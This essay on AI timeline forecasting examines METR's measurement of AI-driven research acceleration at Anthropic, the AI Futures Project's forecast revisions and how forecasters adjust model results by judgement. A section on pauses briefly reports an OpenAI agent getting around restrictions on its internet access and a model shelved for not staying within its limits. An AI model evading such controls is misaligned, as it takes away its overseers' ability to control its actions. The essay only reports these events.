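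The measurement that changed Cotra's mind was noisy. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the range she had given for the end of the year. The test set contained only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time and four of them reliably. Cotra gave little weight to the exact figure of 12 hours and relied partly on other examples, such as AI agents writing a C compiler. She also doubted whether METR could build tasks hard enough to measure horizons through the end of the year. If it can't, nobody will be able to score her forecast exactly.

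Her error shows a limit of starting from a trend and adjusting it. She was right to adjust the long-run trend upward, but probably adjusted it too little. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research, without any people, by the end of 2026, a forecast that is easier to score. If it doesn't, her Brier score on that question will be 0.01.

### *AI 2027* against the calendar

The AI Futures Project graded its *AI 2027* scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The scenario was published in April 2025 and has a superhuman coder arriving 23 months later, in March 2027. At 65% of that pace, the coder would take about 35 months to arrive, which means March 2028. This fits the group's conclusion that an automated coder would arrive in 2028 if the pace held.

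By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The same division then gives a date between the middle of 2027 and January 2028. These calculations assume that this ratio stays constant. In the scenario, progress speeds up because AI takes over more of the research. If that feedback turned out weaker than the scenario assumes, real progress would fall further behind. The group was also grading its own scenario, and some of the predicted events are easier to count than others.

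While these grades were improving, the group's forecasts for the automated coder moved to earlier dates. The table shows the medians Kokotajlo and Lifland gave based on their overall judgment, not only their model.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | New model structure |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | New data and parameters |
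| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New ways to set the requirement |

The December 2025 model revision moved the group's forecast dates later, mainly because it improved the equations. The equations changed little in April 2026, but METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and recent AI systems had continued the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

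A rough calculation separates the effects of Kokotajlo's faster doubling time and his lower required time horizon. His earlier median was about 46 months after January 2026. If each doubling takes 4 months instead of 5.5, that wait falls to about 33 months. Reducing the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about another 6 months. This gives a date in spring 2028, close to his new median. About two-thirds of the shift therefore came from the doubling time, which he could estimate from data, and the rest came from the required horizon, which he lowered because a new AI system had impressed him.

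In August the group changed how the model sets the effective compute an automated coder needs, adding methods based on coding uplift and AI companies' revenue to the one based on time horizons. Each forecaster weighted the three methods. The methods produced similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method without knowing the other methods' results.

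The August forecasts also differ in how soon anyone can test them. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the automated coder runs from January 2027 to April 2030. Halstead's runs from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. If the milestone hasn't arrived by May 2030 and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, it will have missed Kokotajlo's interval, but it could still fall within Lifland's for another 40 years.

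### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The next revision came less than three months later, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, and they interviewed employees. They examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any change was due to AI, and what might stop it from continuing.

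METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes the main result, that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year Anthropic had made about as much progress on the index as in the previous two. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

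Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

AI progress can also speed up for a while because people improve training methods, even if AI contributes nothing to the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to the history of four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, AI systems that work through a problem step by step before answering. A forecaster who mistakes this kind of advance for a feedback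 loop will expect the speed-up to keep growing.

Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. METR acknowledged that the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If, for example, Anthropic's score had been rising by 10 points a year and its strongest competitors' scores by 15, a new pace of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times Anthropic's old pace but less than 1.3 times the competitors'. *The Real World vs the Graphs* attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up. It also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration.

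Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates of how much AI helped. In informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and making one person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

METR also gave reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and automating more research tasks could increase them again. It saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

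Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking most of this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that explaining exactly what was behind the speed-up would give other companies a guide to going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say how much AI was speeding up research. Mother Jones notes that METR depends on Anthropic for access, which has led critics to question how well it can act as a check on the company. METR takes no money from AI companies, and it disclosed that one of the report's authors had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

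Data that OpenAI published on its own research later in November are less dramatic. According to Mother Jones, a measure similar to METR's main one showed only a small increase in OpenAI's rate of progress, even though many employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. If AI assistance alone could double the pace of progress, OpenAI would likely have seen a larger effect. The two companies may use AI differently, or Anthropic's figure may include some catching up.

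METR's second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration overall. A forecaster who relied on that version would have started from too low a figure.

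### From one measurement to a new date

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published their forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given an even chance of reaching this milestone before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. The group now also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

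The revision rests largely on one number, the share of Anthropic's speed-up that is due to AI. METR measured a pace 1.9 times the old one. If 80% of the 0.9 increase is attributed to AI, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of only 1.3 times the old one, the low end of its range. At that pace, the same calculation would give 1.24, which is within the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected in 2026.

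The surprise is large at 1.7 because this factor applies to all progress, including progress from adding chips. AI can't make chips arrive much sooner, so software has to improve by more than 1.7 times its usual rate to speed up the total by that factor. In Kwa's figures, software accounts for about 63% of the growth in effective compute (measured in doublings) and chips for the rest, so software would have to improve about 2.1 times as fast. With a λ of 0.21, that takes about 35 times as much research labour, which in his model means that AI is doing 97% of the work.

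But METR's interviews indicated that people at Anthropic were still doing the research, mainly using AI as an assistant. The two can't easily both be right. Perhaps AI's help was smaller than METR estimated, or extra labour speeds up research much more than Kwa assumed. METR's index may also rise faster than effective compute. Outsiders would need some of the redacted evidence to tell these explanations apart.

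Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the measurement into a date for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in coding and other research help reported by staff | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
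| Extend recent progress in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

These methods overlap a great deal. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the others use information from Anthropic or its employees. If Anthropic had only been catching up with its competitors, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason. Any further speed-up from automation, which the first four methods do not include, would make their dates earlier.

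The date in the last row also depends on how AI's help grew during the year. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because this condition selected runs in which AI's help grew more slowly than in a typical run that reached 1.7 by November.

New data moved the dates in November, while the model's equations and parameter ranges stayed the same. Selecting the runs that fit a measurement is reasonable if the true parameters lie within those ranges. But if the equations leave out the real cause of the acceleration, the selected runs match it for the wrong reason. For example, the model has no term for a company catching up with its competitors. A run can match a speed-up of 1.7 only if AI contributes a great deal to research, and in such a run AI's contribution then increases further.

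In the median surviving run, AI's research taste in September 2026 already matched a median human researcher's. That is hard to reconcile with METR's findings, which McCandlish summarized as showing that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own. Both could still be true, because an AI with a median researcher's taste might fall short of those contributions. Anthropic could test whether its AI systems have that level of taste by having them and its researchers choose between proposed experiments and then comparing the results.

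In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues had a measurement to which their model had given a very low probability. They looked for changes to the model's parameters and structure that would explain the error, but reached no strong conclusion. The December 2025 revision, by contrast, had corrected errors the group could identify, such as the missing limit on experiments.

### Task lengths on real work

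Another objection is that the models may be extending the wrong curve. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares benchmark results with records of how AI performs on research tasks inside Google and OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, AI could do tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons were about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. The original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too high.

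METR's method of measuring task length explains part of the difference. METR times people with general skills, but someone who already knows the project may finish in as little as a tenth of the time. Most researchers at OpenAI and Google already know the projects they work on. Even if the full factor of ten applied, AI's real performance would still fall short of the benchmark estimates by a factor of three or four.

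A constant shortfall would only push back the forecast dates. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every four months, they would reach any given length about 20 months after the benchmark horizons did. A factor of 100 would delay them by a little over two years.

Even this delay may double-count a difficulty that the models already include. Lifland's ten-year requirement allowed for the messiness of real coding, which a horizon measured on real work already reflects. Someone who starts from Naam's horizon of minutes should therefore also lower the ten-year requirement.

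The stronger part of Naam's case is his finding that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* forecast implied. If that continues, the shortfall will widen every month, and no fixed adjustment will correct the forecasts. But four months is a short period, and employees may have started giving AI harder work as it improved. A task that takes an expert 30 minutes in October might then be more difficult than a 30-minute task in June. This would hide some of the progress, and Naam's adjustment for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks doesn't fully account for it.

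His evidence bears less directly on the forecasts of August and November 2026, because the AI Futures Project by then preferred coding uplift to time horizons. An assistant that can be trusted only with short tasks may still save engineers a lot of time if they have hundreds of such tasks a day. But the objection also applies to METR's measurement at Anthropic. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR itself cautioned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. In that case, automating all of AI research could take much longer than the index suggests.

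Naam's records also leave out Anthropic, the only company that METR's report covers. If Anthropic published success rates by task length in the same form as OpenAI does, forecasters could see whether a doubling on the index came with a similar improvement in real work.

### Pauses that the models left out

In 2026 AI companies paused some of their own work, a possibility the timeline models had no term for. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks in August and had kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI paused further training of its most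 capable models in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

These pauses are a small test of an omitted factor. Stopping all progress for two weeks would delay the milestone by two weeks. The actual pauses covered only part of the companies' work, so the August one should have delayed OpenAI by less than that. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the automated coder is more than three years wide, so a delay of this size hardly matters. A pause at one company also doesn't delay the milestone if a competitor reaches it first. METR assessed Anthropic's progress over the late summer and autumn of 2026 and still found it to be about twice the old pace.

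Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. A cancelled release need not delay the automated coder, since that milestone concerns what a company can do internally. But it reduces what outsiders can measure, so forecasters who rely on released models may underestimate how far the companies have got, as METR found had happened with Anthropic's public report.

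The omission could come to matter much more. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. An agreement among the leading companies would delay the milestone far more than a two-week pause at one of them, because no competitor would be left to reach it first.

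The pauses also show that the chance of a slowdown depends on the rest of the forecast. OpenAI stopped work because its systems had become capable enough to get around its controls, so faster progress had made a pause more likely. A modeller who gave every simulated run the same chance of a pause would miss this. Dangerous abilities appear soonest in the runs with the earliest dates, so those runs should have a higher chance of a pause in the next year or two. The length of such a pause is harder to estimate. OpenAI set a two-week pause in August, but in September it made the restart depend on having better safeguards, and nobody can predict from a trend when those will be ready.

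## Adjusting a model's result by judgement

A forecaster whose model has no term for a pause can still allow for one, usually by moving the median of the result and stretching one or both ends of the distribution by hand. Several AI timeline modelers have published such adjustments to their own models' results, along with their reasons.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Model's median | Adjusted median | Main reasons |
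|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 | Unknown errors in the model, outside events |
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 | 2028 | Outside events |
| FutureSearch, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | January 2032 | November 2033 | Government action, trouble at AI companies, other company priorities |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 | Unknown errors, shortage of data |
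| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated coder | 2029 | 2030 | Caution, doubts about the time-horizon trend |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | December 2027 | November 2027 | Pace of events compared with *AI 2027* |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | earlier than his own | January 2030 | Unknown errors, shortage of data |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | earlier than his own | January 2029 | Unknown factors |
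| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | February 2027 | some time in 2027 | Simpler methods gave later dates |

The group's later summary puts the two adjusted medians of December 2025 slightly earlier, at early 2032 and late 2029. Schwarz described FutureSearch's shift as about a year, but its two medians are 22 months apart.

Every adjustment in 2025 moved the forecast date later. Lifland added about 40% to the remaining wait in April and about a third in December. FutureSearch and Kokotajlo each added a little over a quarter.

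Someone who simply distrusts a model should move both ends of its distribution outwards, but few of these forecasters did. In April 2025, all three moved the early end of the 80% interval later by a year. Jurkovic's interval narrowed from 2025–2044 in the gap model to 2026–2040. He also had the time-horizon model, whose interval ended in 2033, so 2040 may have been a compromise between the two models. In December, Lifland moved the late end of his interval from 2062 to 2085. Only Kokotajlo deliberately widened his distribution in both directions, giving a 9% chance of drastic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no artificial general intelligence by 2050.

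The scope of the adjustments was not always clear. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August 2026 that its documents had implied that its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. Since then it has assumed in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Under that assumption, FutureSearch's first reason, government action, would no longer justify a later date.

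### Why unknown errors might mean a later date

Lifland's main reason for moving the date was that his models probably contained mistakes nobody had found. But doubt about a model isn't enough to justify a later median. His April 2025 model gave a median of 44 months until the superhuman coder. If undiscovered errors are as likely to lengthen the wait by a given factor as to shorten it by the same factor, the distribution widens but the median stays at 44 months. To justify a later median, a forecaster needs a reason to think that what the model leaves out is more likely to lengthen the wait than to shorten it.

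One such reason is that real projects include steps nobody listed, and each takes time. For example, the AI Futures Model originally left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI systems after discovering better algorithms. As a result, the model overestimated the chance of very fast progress after the automated coder. Lifland and colleagues corrected this in August 2026 and warned that there might be similar omissions they hadn't thought of.

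Past corrections give this argument some support. The updated forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic shows that five of Lifland's seven changes to the gap model in May 2025 moved its median later and two moved it earlier. All four groups of changes in December 2025 moved the date later. A plausible explanation is that a model that leaves out something progress requires, such as chips for experiments, effectively assumes an unlimited supply of it.

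But models can also leave out things that would speed up progress, and Lifland and Kokotajlo allow for these when forecasting what happens after the automated coder. In December 2025, Lifland's model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years, and he raised this to 60%. He reasoned that AI would also speed up the design and production of chips, and that companies with huge amounts of AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments. He thought unknown errors were a reason to expect slower progress here too, but that these two effects outweighed them. Kokotajlo also adjusted his forecast towards faster progress in this period, and both did so again in August 2026.

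In these forecasts, unknown factors count as delays but accelerators count only if someone can name them, so the result depends on how hard the forecaster looks for accelerators. Halstead's notes from August 2026 include some that also apply before the automated coder arrives. He expected more investment in computing power than was built into the model's inputs, and preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that one AI system already matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. He still thought the remaining unknowns should move his median later.

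Recent experience is another reason not to always add time to a model's forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's own figures for a continuation of existing trends, in an article from March 2025, also turned out too low.

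Over much of the same period, however, events moved more slowly than in *AI 2027*, so the right correction depends on whose forecast it is. Superforecasters should probably have expected faster progress, and the *AI 2027* forecasters somewhat slower. Both findings concern the speed of progress so far, but the remaining steps to a milestone may be harder or easier.

Lifland defended his adjustment partly on the grounds that it had held up well. In December 2025 and again in August 2026, he wrote that he was glad to have moved his first forecast later, because 2030 now looked more accurate than the model's December 2028. But no superhuman coder had arrived, so he was judging both dates against his own newer forecasts, and a forecaster's later opinion is weak evidence for an earlier adjustment. Mowshowitz reports that three months later, in November, Lifland told readers that his median for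 the superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. An AI that replaces all of a company's researchers would presumably do its coding too, so the model's unadjusted date looks better by Lifland's newest forecast.

### Counting the same doubt twice

A forecaster may count unknown problems twice by allowing for them in the model and then adjusting its result for them. The gap model already had a catch-all row for "unknown unknowns", and Lifland gave almost the same reason for his adjustment in April 2025. The two allowances could still cover different things. The row was for abilities an AI might lack, while errors in the code or equations could make the date wrong even if the list of abilities was complete.

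In Lifland's case, any double counting was small. In the rough hand calculation, where 42 months of progress take 22 calendar months, his catch-all row delayed the superhuman coder by less than three months. His adjustment delayed it by about 18 months, taking 2030 to mean mid-2030. Even if the adjustment counted everything in the catch-all row again, it would have been less than three months too large.

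The same calculation shows that the row captured little of what Lifland believed. To produce an 18-month delay inside the model, the catch-all row would have needed another 34 months of progress, for a total of about 40 months instead of 5.5. Some of the 18 months was for geopolitics and the economy, which the row was never meant to cover. But if Lifland thought unknown technical problems could cause most of such a delay, he should have made the row several times larger, unless they were problems that AI can't help solve, which the model can't represent.

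FutureSearch was less likely to count anything twice. It assigned 14.7 months to the catch-all for technical difficulties and adjusted for events outside the laboratory, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or OpenAI losing a lawsuit over its change of legal form.

Double counting can also happen when a model is corrected. The corrections of May 2025 moved the gap model's median to March 2030, close to Lifland's existing adjusted forecast. He had already allowed for unknown errors, some of which he and his critics then found. If he had added another 18 months to the corrected date, he would have counted those errors again. An allowance for unknown errors should therefore shrink as people find and fix them. In December, Lifland wanted a smaller allowance because the new model was better tested. His total shift was still about a year and a half, but by then it also covered a possible shortage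 of data.

The model's inputs may already reflect the doubt that prompts a forecaster to adjust its result. In August 2026 Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time for coding uplift out of respect for researchers who expected slower growth. Adding months to the final date for the same reason would have counted their opinion twice. Halstead noticed this problem when he considered whether AI's poor judgement and unreliable aims would hold coding back. These faults had already reduced the uplift that engineers got from AI, so the measured trend partly reflected them. They would justify a further delay only if AI's judgement and aims improved more slowly than its technical skill.

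### Returning to an earlier opinion

A forecaster who dislikes a model's date can use "unknown factors" to change it to the date they expected all along, so that the model has no influence on the forecast. Forecasters can check for this by asking whether the same reasons would have justified the same adjustment if the model had given a different date. Someone who adds two years for unknown delays when the model gives 2030 should also add about two years when it gives 2034.

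Lifland seems to adjust his model's result rather than replace it with a fixed opinion. Between April and December 2025, his model's median moved from December 2028 to late 2030, and his adjusted median moved later by about the same amount. If he had been returning to a fixed opinion, the adjusted date would have stayed near 2030. The comparison is imperfect because the second forecast was for the automated coder, a slightly easier milestone.

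In December 2025, Kokotajlo mostly followed his model rather than his intuition, because he trusted no other single method more. He intuitively expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, delayed by a year or two, which would put the coding milestone in 2028 or early 2029. His model gave 2029. He then added a year to the model's result, which moved the forecast further from his intuition.

He had several calculations to support a later date. His model gave 2034 if each doubling of the time horizon took the same amount of time, or 2030 if that time was four months, as in the more recent trend. Extrapolating AI companies' revenue growth until their revenue made up most of the world economy gave the early 2030s. He also suspected that the recent acceleration would fade, because companies had been rapidly expanding one kind of training and could not keep doing so at the same rate. But he also had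 private information that pointed to an earlier date.

His final reason was that he should err on the side of caution, which for him meant a later date. This reason is weaker than the others because caution isn't evidence about when the milestone will arrive, though it can guide what people do about a forecast. Which date is cautious also depends on the person's aim. A later date is cautious for someone who wants to avoid making a dramatic claim that turns out wrong, but someone preparing for the dangers of advanced AI would be more cautious to plan for an early one.

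In August 2026, Kokotajlo kept his model's date almost unchanged and became slightly more confident in it, because three ways of setting the requirement for an automated coder gave similar answers. He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they implied. But a forecaster can return to an earlier opinion by choosing inputs as easily as by adjusting the result. The group acknowledged that its members might still have chosen inputs that supported their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting his own inputs.

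### Adjusted sales forecasts

No adjusted forecast for an AI milestone has come due, but companies that make or sell goods adjust thousands of forecasts every month. Software predicts each product's sales from past sales, and planners then change some of the predictions, for example when they know a promotion is coming.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and Nikolopoulos, 2009) compared more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to improve it than raising it. Upward adjustments were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

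An adjustment improves a forecast only if it is in the right direction and less than twice as large as the software's error. If the software predicts sales of 1,000 and the company sells 1,100, raising the forecast to 1,150 halves the error, but raising it to 1,300 doubles it. Planners with no useful information choose the right direction about half the time and sometimes adjust too far even then, so their adjustments make forecasts worse more often than better. This may explain the results for small adjustments, if planners made many of them without any particular information and made large ones when they knew about something specific.

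Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Do Experts' Adjustments on Model-Based SKU-Level Forecasts Improve Forecast Quality?*, studied a pharmaceutical company and found that adjusted forecasts were at best as accurate as the model's and often worse. They concluded that the experts had given their own knowledge too much weight. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) found that in a retailer's data, large upward adjustments were common but often inaccurate, while large downward ones were rarer and more accurate, so size alone does not show whether an adjustment is good.

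The choice of error measure also affects whether adjustments appear to help. If a company predicts sales of 100 and sells 20, the error is 400% of actual sales. If it predicts 20 and sells 100, the error is only 80%. Percentage errors therefore give much more weight to forecasts that are too high than to those that are too low. Davydenko and Fildes (2013) used a measure that treats both kinds of error equally and found that adjustments improved accuracy on average, even though some traditional measures showed a loss of accuracy.

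If experts tend to adjust too much, a simple remedy is to halve the adjustment. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), Blattberg and Hoch found that an equal average of a model's forecast and a manager's was more accurate than either alone. For Lifland's first forecast, halving the adjustment would have meant adding nine months instead of 18, which gives September 2029.

These studies can't show whether AI timelines should move earlier or later, because sales planners may want high sales and timeline forecasters have different hopes and fears. The studies probably do give timeline forecasters reason to be suspicious of an adjustment they make every time, such as Lifland's shift to later dates. Planners learn the actual sales within weeks, while timeline forecasters wait much longer for outcomes, so there is little reason to expect the forecasters to be better at adjusting.

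### The broken leg

Meehl, who began the comparison of formulas with clinical judgement, also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data, so anyone who knows about the injury should predict that he will stay at home.

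The example works because the fact is certain and its effect is overwhelming. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. To bring it below 50%, a new fact must be more than nine times as likely on days when the professor stays home as on days when he goes out. A fresh plaster cast easily meets that standard. If he looked tired this afternoon, and he is twice as likely to look tired on days when he stays home, the chance falls only to 82%, so the best prediction is still that he will go.

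People tend to see too many exceptions to a formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, reported that when clinicians could freely overrule a formula, their changes introduced more errors than they corrected. They concluded that people should rarely overrule formulas.

By this standard, most published reasons for adjusting timelines are not broken legs. FutureSearch listed events that might happen, such as an invasion of Taiwan. An invasion that cut off the supply of advanced chips would justify a large adjustment to any of these models' results. Until that happens, a forecaster can estimate the probability of an invasion and give a separate, later distribution of dates for the case where it occurs, instead of moving every date by the same amount. Kokotajlo's private information might have been a broken leg, but readers had no way to judge it.

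METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled comes closer to the plaster cast because it was a specific measurement, but its wide range made it much less certain. According to Mother Jones, Cotra thought the debate urgently needed far more concrete evidence, and of better quality. Lifland and colleagues selected the model's runs that matched the measurement and compared the result with simpler methods, rather than just moving their old date by hand. This was a sensible response to an uncertain measurement.

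New evidence should change only the part of a forecast that it bears on. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objected that the AI Futures Project had used METR's measurement of progress towards automating AI research to also forecast AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything. People who expect a long gap between the two often argue that AI companies will have trouble collecting data from other fields. METR's report contains no evidence against that view, which is a good reason to revise the date for automating AI research more than the date for outperforming experts. Tadepalli also thought that more computing power for experiments had probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration, in which case AI would account for less of it.

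An allowance for unknown errors can't be justified as a broken-leg exception, because it doesn't rest on a specific fact that the model leaves out. It needs a record showing that similar forecasts have tended to be wrong in the same direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) began such a record in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* by measuring how fast events were moving compared with their scenario. In August, Kokotajlo used it to adjust his forecast. A pace of 75% of the scenario's implied an automated coder in mid-2027, about six months before his model's date. He moved his forecast one month earlier, in effect giving the record about one-sixth of the weight. That weight seems reasonable, since the record covers a single scenario graded by the people who wrote it.

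### Recording an adjustment so that others can check it

These cases suggest a few rules. The first is to name the factor behind each adjustment. In *Improving the Voluntary Integration of Statistical Forecasts and Judgment* (2000), Goodwin asked people to state that they wanted to change a statistical forecast and to give a reason. They made fewer harmful changes and still made the useful ones. Naming factors also makes double counting easier to spot. If a modeller later adds training data to the equations, the forecaster can remove the allowance for a data shortage and keep the rest. Lifland published a list of the adjustments he had considered, but his December 2025 summary gives only one combined shift for data and unknown errors.

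Forecasters should also write down the direction and size of an adjustment before they see the model's date, so that it is harder to return to an earlier opinion. For example, Naam objects that AI does much worse on messy real work, and his OpenAI figures suggest a delay of about 20 months. A forecaster could write down that delay in advance, subtract whatever the model already allows for messy work, and revise the figure when companies publish new data.

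The forecaster should then publish both the model's date and the adjusted one, so that people can score them separately. The adjusted median will prove closer if the milestone arrives after the midpoint between the two dates. That midpoint is September 2029 for Lifland's first adjustment, December 2032 for FutureSearch's, and about the start of 2030 for the one Kokotajlo made in December 2025.

The width of the distribution should be scored separately. In December 2025, Lifland added 23 years to the late end of his 80% interval. Under the interval score used for the COVID-19 forecasts, those extra years add a 23-point penalty if the milestone arrives by 2062, when the shorter interval ended. The shorter interval would have received a 10-point penalty for each year the milestone arrived after 2062, so the longer interval scores better only if the milestone arrives more than 2.3 years after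 that date.

A single milestone can't show much about anyone's skill at adjusting, even if both the model's date and the adjusted date are on record. If a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, all the adjustments of April 2025 will have made the forecasts worse, but they will all have failed because of the same event. Forecasters could learn more by making the same kind of adjustment to forecasts that come due sooner, such as coding uplift or the score on a capabilities index in three months' time. After a few years they would have dozens of pairs of forecasts to compare, and could see whether their allowances for unknown factors had usually been in the right direction.

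## Formal ways to allow for what a model leaves out

When forecasters adjust a model's date by hand, readers can see how far the date moved but not how much doubt about the model would justify the move. Statisticians and risk researchers have developed methods that make this doubt explicit. The inputs still depend on judgment, but readers can dispute each one separately.

### Mixing the model with a fallback

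Any calculated probability assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to drop that assumption:

P(event) = P(event | sound) × P(sound) + P(event | unsound) × P(unsound).

They were writing about catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed and that, if it is, the chance of the disaster is also one in a thousand. The reader's overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

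The same amount of doubt hardly affects a moderate probability. If a model gives 70% and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, the formula changes the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Forecasters who change a timeline noticeably must therefore think the model has a substantial chance of being wrong.

Halstead's adjustment of August 2026 shows how substantial. His version of the AI Futures Model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. He did so by judgement, but the formula can show which beliefs would produce the same result. With a weight of 0.8 on the model, the fallback probability q for 2030 has to satisfy

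0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × q = 60%,

so q is 20%. For 2035, taking the model's figure as 90%, the fallback is 40%. Other weights imply other fallbacks.

| Weight on the model | Fallback for January 2030 | Fallback for January 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% |

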